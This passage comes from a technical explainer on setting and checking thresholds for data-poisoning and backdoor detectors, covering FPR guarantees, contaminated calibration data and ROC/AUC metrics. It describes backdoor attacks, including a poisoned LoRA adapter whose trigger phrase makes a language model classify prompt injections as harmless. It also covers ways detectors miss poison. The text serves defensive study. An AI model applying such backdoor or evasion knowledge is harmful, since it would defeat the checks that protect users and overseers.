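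With the minimum of 299 clean cases, the defender must set the threshold at the highest score to be confident that the FPR is at most 1%. The average FPR is then 0.33%, a third of what the defender was willing to accept, and the stricter threshold may miss attacks that a 1% threshold would catch. More clean data brings the average closer to 1%. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is the 996th-lowest score and the average FPR is 0.5%. With 10,000 cases, the average rises to 0.84%.

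### The theorem for backdoor detectors

Xian and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind for detectors of inputs with a trigger. Their threshold is the clean score at the empirical quantile

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If the calibration scores and future clean scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the true FPR is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

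The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the share of the $n$ calibration scores below any value differs from the true share by no more than the square-root term. The share of calibration scores below the threshold is $1-\alpha$ plus that term, so when this bound holds, the true share below the threshold is at least $1-\alpha$ and the true share above it is at most $\alpha$.

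The theorem makes the detector much stricter than the guarantee requires. With Xian and colleagues' default of 1,000 clean cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction is 4.3 percentage points, so a 5% FPR target puts the threshold at the 99.3% quantile, and the average FPR is about 0.8%. The binomial rule gives the same 95% confidence with the threshold at the 962nd score, roughly the 96.2% quantile, and the average FPR is 3.9%.

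The difference arises because the inequality covers every possible threshold at once. It applies the same margin in the tail as in the middle of the distribution, although the share of scores beyond a tail threshold varies much less from sample to sample. The inequality does let the defender look at the clean scores before choosing $\alpha$, whereas the binomial rule requires choosing the target first. But low targets require many clean cases, because the theorem applies only if the correction is smaller than $\alpha$. A 1% target requires more than 18,444.

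| Target FPR | Minimum for an average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence, binomial rule | Minimum for 95% confidence, Xian and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.84 million |

When the correction is too large, Xian and colleagues use the highest clean score as the threshold. Their theorem does not cover this case, but the binomial argument does. With 1,000 clean cases, this threshold has a true FPR below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

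The experiments provide little evidence about the guarantee at low FPRs. Xian and colleagues plot the FPR against the target for ten attacks on each of two image datasets and report that the two match. The plots run from 0 to 100%, so a gap of four percentage points is hard to see. The plots also show averages over ten repetitions, while the theorem concerns how often individual thresholds fail.

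The theorem's assumptions also need checking. Xian and colleagues' score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average of the clean validation data. Using the same cases to compute that average and set the threshold violates exchangeability. IDEA avoids this problem by splitting its clean data. Xian and colleagues instead adjust the score until a statistical test finds no difference between the cases used to fit it and held-out cases, but a test can miss a small difference.

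### Guarantees for a batch, and for misses

To test whether a batch of data contains any poison, a defender can combine the p-values of the whole batch with Fisher's method, which assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new case looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch has three times as many cases as the calibration set, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm on 20.5% of clean batches.

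The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works despite this dependence. It limits the expected share of clean cases among those flagged, which is close to limiting 1 minus precision. For a batch of $m$ cases and a limit of $q$, it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th lowest p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the $i$ cases with the lowest p-values. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes corrections that make it hold for a particular set with high probability, but they reduce the number of anomalies caught.

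Keeping the share of wrong flags low takes a lot of clean data when poisoning is rare. If the defender wants at most 10% of flags to be wrong in the earlier training set of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, then flagging about 100 examples requires p-values of about 0.0001 or less. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set needs about 10,000 clean cases, however well the detector separates poisoned from clean examples.

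By the same reasoning, calibrating on poisoned samples instead of clean ones can limit misses. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) first selects image–text pairs that are probably poisoned, then calibrates on those. At a 5% setting, no more than 5% of poisoned pairs should pass as clean. This limit holds only if the selected pairs are almost all poisoned and are exchangeable with the poisoned pairs the detector will be run on.

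### When each clean sample is a trained model

A detector that judges whole models needs clean models for calibration, and these have to be trained. Lelle (2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) studied LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people download to customise a language model. Lelle's adapters enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a model's instructions. With a poisoned adapter, the model treated injections as harmless when the input included a phrase citing an internet standard.

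The detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter then classifies the injections as harmless. The score is the highest of these rates minus their average. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025, the highest score among four clean adapters, and it caught all 30 poisoned adapters. When none of the test phrases cited that kind of standard, a recalibrated threshold caught 25 of the 30.

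Zero false alarms among four adapters is weak evidence of a low false positive rate (FPR), because the threshold was chosen to produce that result. If a new clean adapter is exchangeable with the four, it has a one-in-five chance of exceeding their highest score. Solving $(1-\alpha)^4 = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the true FPR, $\alpha$. Lelle acknowledges that the threshold describes these four adapters and not clean adapters in general. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used a single clean Qwen model, for which the corresponding limit is 95%.

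Lelle also tested a score based only on an adapter's weights, which measures how much the size of the changes varies across the model. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the lowest poisoned one scored 1.062. On these figures, the gap is about a third of the spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread. A fifth clean adapter could easily score as high as the lowest poisoned one.

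More clean adapters would help only if they resembled the ones under inspection. The weight threshold came from adapters of rank 16 (rank determines an adapter's size). It flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8. An adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so Lelle suggests a separate threshold for each rank. Each threshold would need 59 clean adapters to limit the false positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence. The study trained 34 adapters in this group, and even if all of them had been clean, the limit would have been 8.4%.

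### A certified detector for whole models

Xiang, Xiong and Li address the shortage by training clean models themselves. Their certified backdoor detector, *CBD* (2023), comes with a certificate describing a set of attacks that it is guaranteed to catch. It is unrelated to the input filter that Xian and colleagues also call CBD.

The detector takes one image from each of the model's $K$ classes and makes 1,024 copies of it, each with different random noise. For each image, it records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages these shares over the $K$ images and uses the largest average as the detection score. If the noise doesn't change a clean four-class model's predictions, each class has an average of 0.25. If a backdoor makes the model assign half of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target class, the target class's average rises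 to $(1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4$, or 0.625. This happens when the trigger is a small change to the image and keeps working under noise, because some noisy copies then fall in the same region as images with the trigger.

To set the threshold, Xiang, Xiong and Li trained 100 "shadow models" for each of three image datasets and 50 for a fourth, using 5,000 or 10,000 clean images. The models under inspection had more training data, so they are not exchangeable with the shadow models. The FPR guarantee therefore assumes that a shadow model is at least as likely to exceed any given score as a clean model trained on the larger amount of data. If so, the threshold is, if anything, too high, and flags fewer clean models than the target rate allows. Measured scores supported the assumption on all four datasets, but a defender normally can't check it, because doing so requires models trained on the larger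 amount of data that are known to be clean.

The certificate covers an attack if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\tau) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The quantity $\pi$ measures how reliably the trigger works under noise: it is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that reach the target class. With $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.95$, the certificate covers any trigger with a size below 1.64. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether a particular attack satisfies the condition. This is how a detector can have a guaranteed TPR without contradicting Xian and colleagues: the guarantee assumes something about the attack.

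Xiang, Xiong and Li tested 50 attacks per dataset, using small random patterns as triggers. At the best settings, the certificate covered 98% of attacks on GTSRB, 84% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the harder TinyImageNet. In the same order, the detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of attacks, with false alarms on 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% of clean models.

On the first three datasets, those best certified rates came from discarding the highest 20% of the shadow scores as outliers before setting the threshold. This lowers the threshold and weakens the FPR guarantee. If $\beta$ is the discarded share, the limit with many shadow models is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta$, which is 24% here instead of the nominal 5%. A second experiment on CIFAR-10, with more conventional triggers and a noise level chosen from the shadow models, shows the effect. It used 20 clean models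 and 20 backdoored models per trigger, and the certified rates are in parentheses.

| Shadow scores discarded | Limit on FPR | Measured FPR | TPR, small square | TPR, chessboard pattern | TPR, blended pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 50% (5%) | 100% (90%) | 45% (30%) |
| 10% | 14.5% | 20% | 75% (20%) | 100% (95%) | 55% (35%) |
| 20% | 24% | 25% | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) |

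There were no false alarms on GTSRB or SVHN at any of the three settings, though zero out of 20 is compatible with a true FPR of up to 14%. The small square is hard to certify because it changes a few pixels by a large amount, which makes $\Delta$ large.

The detector also fails on WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly and in a different way. Its trigger stops working when noise is added, so it leaves little trace in the model's predictions around clean images. Xiang, Xiong and Li used this weakness to defend against the attack by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, which sharply reduced WaNet's success rate with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

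## What happens when the clean data are unrepresentative, contaminated or missing?

A threshold set on clean data keeps its intended false positive rate (FPR) only if the calibration cases are exchangeable with the clean cases that come later. If the calibration data come from a different mix of sources, the detector can flag several times as many clean cases as planned. If they contain undetected poisoned examples, the threshold usually rises and the detector misses more attacks. A defender with no clean data can still compute a threshold but cannot check it. One simple rule caught 91% of the poisoned labels in one attack and 68% in another.

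### Clean data from a different mix

A good overall true negative rate (TNR) can hide a high false positive rate (FPR) on one source, just as it can hide a high FPR on one class. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases come from source A and 10% from source B, and the TNR is 95%. The detector might flag 5% of each source, or it might flag 2% of A and 32% of B, since $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%$. In the second case, if B later grows to half of the data, the detector will flag 17% of all clean cases, although neither source has changed. A defender can predict this only by measuring the FPR on each source separately.

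*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of image–text pairs without a clean calibration set. It ranks every pair on six features, such as whether similar images have similar captions, and looks for pairs that several rankings place near the top, so the rest of the collection serves as the reference. Across 19 attack settings, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones.

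Li and colleagues also ran it on collections with no poison, first on one source at a time and then on a mixture drawn equally from four sources.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (captioned web images) | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| CIRR (an image-retrieval dataset) | not reported | 25.77% |
| COCO training set (everyday scenes) | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO validation set | 5.01% | 5.73% |
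| Whole mixture | | 20.00% |

The share of CC3M that TraceGuard removed rose eightfold when the surrounding data changed. CC3M and CIRR together made up 84% of what it removed from the mixture, so a model trained on the filtered data would see much less of both. Requiring several features to agree did not prevent this. When TraceGuard filtered CC3M alone, it removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top tenth on at least three features, even though all of these pairs were clean. The procedure also always removes some data, because if no share of the collection stands out enough, it removes the smallest share on its list.

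The makeup of the clean data also matters when the reference set is very small. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has verified a few training images as clean or poisoned. It scores every other image by the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, with more weight on those that resemble the image, and removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

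SAGE wrongly removed about 180–220 of the 49,500 clean images when its clean examples were balanced across classes, and about 1,500–2,200 when they were chosen at random. The paper's main results imply a higher figure for the balanced set, 350–500 against the same attacks, but even compared with that, random sampling led to at least three times as many wrong removals. Missing classes probably explain much of the difference. A random draw of 20 images from ten equal classes leaves at least one class without an example 79% of the time. Clean images in that class then have no close clean match, so the verified poisons have more influence on their scores.

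A class-balanced set of verified images helps SAGE because SAGE compares each image with them directly. But a single quantile threshold for all classes needs calibration data with the same class proportions as the incoming data, which may be far from balanced.

### False alarms when there is no poison

Some detectors train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal activations, so their false alarms can vary from one training run to the next. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two such methods. Spectral signatures score each example by how far it lies from its class average along the direction in which the class varies most. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and treats the smaller as poisoned. Because it divides even clean classes, Tamang flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most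 35% of the class.

Tamang trained five models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The clustering flagged nothing in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 (3.46%) and 1,499 (3.00%) of the 50,000 images. The average over the five runs is 1.3%, though no single run was close to that rate. On a set of chest X-rays, the clustering raised no false alarms in any of the five runs.

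Tamang does not identify the cause, but the counts suggest that the smaller group in one class may have fallen just under the 35% limit. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so if all 1,731 flags came from one class, that group made up 34.6% of it. The overall FPR of 3.46% would then mean that the detector had discarded about a third of one class. With a slightly different model, the same class could have split 36 to 64, and the detector would have flagged nothing.

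A fixed, pretrained model avoids this variation, but the results then depend on which model the defender chooses. When Li and colleagues replaced TraceGuard's image and text encoders, the share of clean pairs it removed in one attack setting rose from 7.39% to 49.90%. A threshold that suits one trained model or encoder may not suit another, so the defender should recalibrate after changing either.

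Detectors that assume some poison is present can wrongly flag a large share of a clean dataset. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. ASSET, a 2023 method that chooses its own cut-off, flagged 37.02% of the images, or about 18,500. Confusion Training flagged 6.59%, and the paper's own method, Telltale, flagged 1.24%. The comparison used one dataset and was run by the developers of a competing method, so the exact figure for ASSET needs independent confirmation.

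The same tests show that a low FPR on a poisoned dataset may not carry over to a clean one. ASSET flagged only 1.46% of clean images when the dataset contained poison from the Narcissus attack. Telltale's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest FPR in all evaluations, but that is half of Telltale's FPR on clean CIFAR-10.

Telltale tracks the model's error on each example during training, then groups examples whose errors changed in similar ways. Its clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, can put all the data in one group and treat isolated points as outliers. When Gao, Peng and colleagues substituted k-means, which had to form two groups, the detector flagged 51% of a clean dataset. With k-means it also caught 97% of the poison in a poisoned dataset, so a test on poisoned data alone would have made k-means look usable.

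### Poison in the calibration set

With 1,000 calibration cases and a target FPR of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score, and 50 cases lie above it. If the 20 highest-scoring cases are poisoned, only 30 of the 980 clean cases lie above the threshold, and the true FPR is about 3%. The true positive rate (TPR) may fall too, because the threshold is higher than the defender intended and some attacks may score just below it.

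If the 50 highest-scoring cases are poisoned, the threshold is the highest clean score. With more than 50 poisoned cases, the threshold falls among the poisoned scores, and the detector starts to miss the attack that contaminated the set. The table assumes that every poisoned case scores higher than every clean one and that later poisoned cases have similar scores.

| Poisoned cases among the 1,000 | True FPR | TPR against the same attack |
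|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 50 | about 0.1% | 100% |
| 100 | about 0% | 50% |
| 200 | about 0% | 25% |

A routine check would not reveal the problem. If the test cases come from the same contaminated pool, the detector flags about 5% of them, as planned.

With a stricter target, less contamination is enough to distort the threshold. At a 1% target, ten poisoned cases can take up every place above the threshold. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, a single poisoned case can set it. The normal-fit rule is also fragile, because extreme scores inflate the standard deviation. Suppose clean scores follow a standard normal distribution, and 2% of the calibration cases are poisoned with a score of 10. The fitted mean is 0.2 and the fitted standard deviation is 1.71, so a 5% target puts the threshold at 3.02 instead of 1.645. The true FPR is then 0.13%,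 compared with about 3% under the quantile rule.

Contamination is likely when poison is hard to see. Han and colleagues cite the 2023 study *Meta-Sift*, in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels still matched their content. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poison, a supposedly clean set of 1,000 images contains about nine poisoned ones. If those nine have the highest scores, a threshold set on these images for a 5% FPR has a true FPR of about 4%, and one set for 1% has a true FPR of about 0.1%.

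*Meta-Sift* found much greater damage than this arithmetic predicts. According to Han and colleagues' account of the paper, five defences that rely on clean data broke down with less than 1% of that data poisoned, and one poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than random guessing. That much contamination would move a 5% quantile threshold only slightly. The damage is probably greater because such defences also use their clean examples to train or tune the detector, where a few bad examples can distort every score.

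### Cleaning a contaminated set

A defender can try to extract a clean subset from suspect data, as the Meta-Sift method does. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that this is easier than finding all the poison. In a dataset with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned examples, a method can choose the 4,500 examples that look safest and leave out every doubtful case. Han and colleagues tested the harder task by having Meta-Sift discard the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. The discarded images included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average, but this is little evidence of how pure the images ranked most likely to be clean were.

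Even a subset with no poisoned examples can be a poor calibration set. A method that selects the safest-looking examples leaves out unusual clean ones, which should determine the threshold. If it drops the most suspicious 5% of an entirely clean set, the 95% quantile of the remaining scores is only the 90.25% quantile of the full set, so the true FPR is 9.75% instead of 5%.

A defender who can put a limit on the contamination can correct for it by discarding the highest share $\beta$ of the calibration scores before setting the threshold. The FPR is then at most about $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta$, as with the certified detector's discarded shadow-model scores. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 2\%$, the FPR is 5% if the discarded scores were all poisoned and 6.9% if they were all clean. Protecting against 2% contamination therefore raises the FPR by at most 1.9 percentage points. The correction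 does not repair parts of the detector that the poison has already distorted.

SAGE instead uses the poisoned examples that an inspection finds, with their correct labels. It needs only about 20 clean images, which an expert can examine more carefully than 1,000. But a mistake would matter more in such a small set, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when one of the "clean" images is poisoned.

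### Setting a threshold without clean data

Pal and colleagues argue that setting a threshold is almost impossible without prior knowledge, such as the poisoning rate. The right value depends on the poisoning rate, the attack and the dataset, and the user knows only the dataset. The results in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* make it possible to test this claim.

The attack in that study, FLIP, changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 but none of the images. In the truck-to-deer version, the trained model classifies trucks with a trigger pattern as deer. The dog-to-cat version is harder to detect because the two classes look more alike.

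Without clean data, a defender first needs a reference that the poison has not affected. The study scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. When it used a model trained on the poisoned labels to find these neighbours, a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one only 55% of the time on dog-to-cat, barely better than chance. With DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the figure was 97%. But DINOv2 already represents the CIFAR-10 classes well, and it may do worse on medical scans or satellite images.

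A second score measures how much better an image matches the average of another class than the average of its own. Those averages include the mislabelled images, so the study also tested recomputing them without the 20% of each class farthest from its average. This ranked the poisoned images slightly higher but made little difference to the retrained models. With equal numbers of deletions, the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time with the recomputed averages and 0.4% with the original ones on truck-to-deer, and 25.7% and 23.0% respectively on dog-to-cat.

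The study compares two rules that need no clean data. The fixed cut flags every score above 0.5. Otsu's rule, which comes from image processing, tries every possible cut in the histogram of scores and chooses the one that maximises

$$w_0 w_1 (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2 ,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of images below and above the cut, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean scores. This favours a cut between two large, well-separated groups. The table includes a threshold from 1,000 trusted images for comparison. The numbers of clean images follow from the other figures.

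| Attack and score | Rule | Images flagged | Clean images among them | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer, neighbours | Fixed cut | 2,981 | about 1,610 | 91.3% |
| | Otsu | 5,746 | about 4,260 | 99.1% |
| | Trusted images, 5% FPR | 3,367 | about 1,960 | 93.5% |
| Truck-to-deer, class averages | Fixed cut | 61 | 0 | 4.1% |
| | Otsu | 1,405 | about 80 | 88.3% |
| | Trusted images, 5% FPR | 3,661 | about 2,170 | 99.3% |
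| Dog-to-cat, neighbours | Fixed cut | 2,728 | about 1,710 | 67.7% |
| | Otsu | 5,917 | about 4,480 | 95.7% |
| | Trusted images, 5% FPR | 3,739 | about 2,510 | 81.9% |
| Dog-to-cat, class averages | Fixed cut | 3 | 0 | 0.2% |
| | Otsu | 1,630 | about 570 | 70.8% |
| | Trusted images, 5% FPR | 3,607 | about 2,220 | 92.2% |

The fixed cut works reasonably well with the neighbour score because 0.5 marks the point where most of the neighbours disagree with the label. The other score has no natural midpoint, and the same cut misses almost all the poisoned images. Even the neighbour score missed many on dog-to-cat. After the flagged images were deleted and the model was retrained, that attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 94.7%. On truck-to-deer, success fell from 99.7% to 8.6%.

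Otsu's rule adapts to the scale of the score. With the neighbour score, it caught more poison than the threshold from trusted images did, but it also flagged about 9% of the clean data. It would also set a cut in a dataset with no poison. Most of the images it flagged with the neighbour score were clean images whose neighbours had other labels, and many of these would probably exceed the cut even without an attack. The study did not retrain a model after deleting the images that Otsu's rule flagged, so it is unknown how the deletion would affect the attack.

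Defenders can also assume a poisoning rate and flag a share of the data based on it. Spectral signatures and a later variant, SPECTRE, flag 1.5 times the highest rate the defender thinks plausible. If that rate is 3%, they flag 4.5% of the dataset, whatever it contains. A clean dataset of 50,000 examples would then produce 2,250 false alarms, and if 10% of the examples were poisoned, the TPR would be at most 45%.

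Knowing the exact poisoning rate may not be enough either. On dog-to-cat, the 1,492 images with the highest neighbour scores included only 38.8% of the poison, although almost exactly that many images were poisoned. When an attack called TokenSwap poisoned half the dataset, Li and colleagues found that a cut at the true rate caught 50.8% of the poison, about what deleting half the data at random would catch. TraceGuard's full procedure also deleted half the data but caught 92.1%. Against a different attack that poisoned 20% of the data, the cut at the true rate reduced the attack's success to 0.01%, whereas TraceGuard deleted the wrong examples and left it at 90%.

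A detector's settings can also hide an assumption about the poisoning rate. Tamang's 35% limit on the smaller group assumes that poison never makes up more than about a third of a class. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the poison made up a third of the target class, and the clustering caught 96% of it. At 10%, the poison made up half the class, and the clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. The limit would explain this, but Tamang did not check whether the groups suppressed by the limit had separated the poison from the clean images.

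The detector from Pal and colleagues has a fixed threshold built into its score, although they describe it as threshold-free. It works like SCALE-UP, but applies a mask meant to isolate the trigger before scaling the pixel values. Each unchanged prediction adds one to the score, each changed prediction subtracts one, and the detector flags the image if the total is positive. This is a majority vote, like the 0.5 threshold on the neighbour score, and it also relies on the midpoint being a meaningful place to set the threshold.

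"Almost impossible" is therefore too strong. Both the fixed cut and Otsu's rule caught over 90% of the poison on truck-to-deer with the neighbour score, without clean data or a known poisoning rate. But it is hard for a defender to know when a rule has worked. The fixed cut flagged 2,981 images in one attack and 2,728 in the other, and a defender could not tell from those counts that it had missed 9% of the poison in the first and 32% in the second.

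## What do the ROC curve and AUC measure?

A ROC curve shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses at each possible threshold on a detector's score. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It measures how well the detector ranks cases overall, and it can be high even when the detector catches almost nothing at the low false positive rates (FPRs) that most defenders need.

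### Building a curve by hand

Suppose a test set has ten clean cases with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and five poisoned cases with scores 6.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11 and 12. With a threshold of 12, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, each poisoned case it passes moves the curve up by a fifth, and each clean case moves it right by a tenth.

| Flag scores above | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | TPR | FPR |
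|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 60% | 0% |
| 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 10% |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 80% | 30% |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 40% |
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

Flagging scores above 10 catches three of the five poisoned cases with no false alarms. Flagging scores above 9 catches a fourth at an FPR of 10%. To catch the fifth, the detector must flag four clean cases. The best of these thresholds, if picked from the finished curve, is an oracle threshold, because drawing the curve required knowing which cases were poisoned.

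When a poisoned and a clean case have the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the curve slopes up and to the right instead of moving in one direction at a time. No threshold can produce the operating points between the ends of a sloping line, and a long line contains a wide range of them. The neighbour score in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* is a count out of 20, so it has only 21 possible values. In the truck-to-deer attack, 396 of the 50,000 images share the highest value, so any threshold flags either all 396 or none of them.

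### AUC as a probability

The area under the example curve consists of ten vertical strips, one for each clean case and each 0.1 wide. The strip for the clean case with score 10 is 0.6 high, the next three are 0.8 high and the other six are 1 high, so the total area is 0.90.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 50 ways to pair a poisoned case with a clean one. The poisoned case with score 6.5 outscores six clean cases, the one with 9.5 outscores nine, and the other three outscore all ten. That makes 45 of the 50 pairs, or 0.90. In general, with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean cases,

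$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs where poisoned} > \text{clean}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{n_p\, n_c} .$$

Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They pointed out that the same quantity was already known as the Wilcoxon statistic, which tests whether one of two groups tends to have higher values. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal), and the area and the pair count both came to 0.893. Neither calculation assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, and only the order of the scores matters. If the highest poisoned score in the earlier example were 1,000 instead of 12, the AUC would still be 0.90.

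Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the scores are useless. If half the poisoned cases scored above every clean case and the other half below every clean case, the AUC would be 0.5, yet a threshold just above the highest clean score would catch half the poisoned cases with no false alarms.

An AUC below 0.5 means that poisoned cases tend to score lower than clean ones. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUC of $A$ into $1-A$, but the defender has to know in advance that the sign is wrong. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a case where the correct sign depends on the poisoning rate. They trained CLIP models on poisoned image–caption pairs and tested local intrinsic dimensionality, a score that measures how quickly the number of neighbouring examples grows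 with distance. Its AUC was 99.3% with 0.01% of the data poisoned, 69.8% with 0.1%, and 0.3% with 1%. Either sign works almost perfectly at one of these rates and fails almost completely at another, so a defender who does not know the poisoning rate does not know which sign to use.

### Why a high AUC can hide a low TPR

FPRs from 0 to 1% take up one hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so a detector that catches nothing in that range loses at most 0.01 of AUC. More generally, a detector with an AUC of $A$ can have a true positive rate (TPR) of zero at every FPR below $1-A$. Suppose every poisoned case scores below the top 5% of clean cases and above the other 95%. The AUC is then 0.95, but the detector catches no poison at any FPR below 5%.

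Real scores are rarely that extreme, and a calculation with two normal distributions gives a better idea of what to expect. Let clean scores have mean 0 and poisoned scores mean $d$, both with standard deviation 1. The difference between a random poisoned score and a random clean one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at FPR } \alpha = \Phi(d - z_\alpha),$$

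where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of clean scores exceed. An AUC of 0.95 requires $d = 2.326$. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is also 2.326. It falls exactly on the mean of the poisoned scores, and the detector misses half the poison.

| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
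| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

These figures change if the two groups have different spreads. With an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at 1% FPR is 16% if the poisoned scores have half the spread of the clean ones, and 75% if they have twice the spread. The AUC can stay the same because a wider spread of poisoned scores raises the TPR at low FPRs and lowers it at high FPRs, and the two effects cancel in the total area.

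### Other measures and the questions they answer

Several other measures describe part of the curve or replace one of its axes. The last column applies each of them to the example.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at a fixed FPR | If I accept this many false alarms, how much poison do I catch? | 80% at 10% FPR |
| FPR at 95% TPR | If I need to catch nearly all the poison, how many clean cases do I flag? | 40% |
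| Partial AUC | How much poison do I catch on average over a range of low FPRs? | 70% for FPRs from 0 to 20% |
| Precision at a given recall | When I catch this share of the poison, how many of my flags are correct? | 80% at 80% recall |

The FPR at 95% TPR depends on the poisoned cases with the lowest scores. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* reports a stricter version, the FPR at 100% TPR, which depends on only the lowest-scoring poisoned case. If that case in the example scored 1.5 instead of 6.5, the FPR at 100% TPR would rise from 40% to 90%, while the AUC would fall only from 0.90 to 0.80.

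Partial AUC is the area under one part of the curve. *LeakBoost* (2026), which studies privacy attacks, recommends it as more stable than the TPR at one FPR. In the example, the area between 0 and 20% FPR is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.14$. Dividing by the width of 0.2 gives the average TPR of 70%. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, offer a third version, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5:

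$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}\right),$$

where min and max are the areas for a random and a perfect detector over the same range. This gives 0.83. The same result can therefore appear in a paper as 0.14, 0.70 or 0.83, so a reader needs to know both the range and the scaling.

A logarithmic FPR axis makes the low end of the curve visible by giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. The axis cannot include zero, and the number of clean cases in the test set limits how low a nonzero FPR can be. The example has ten clean cases, so its lowest nonzero FPR is 10%.

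Precision–recall curves plot the share of flags that are correct (precision) against the share of poison caught (recall). They help a defender estimate how much clean data a filter will remove, but unlike ROC curves, they depend on how common poisoning is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. A random detector's precision equals the poisoning rate, so an area of 0.35 under the precision–recall curve is barely better than chance if a third of the cases are poisoned, but far better than chance if 3% are.

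### Should AUC be the main result?

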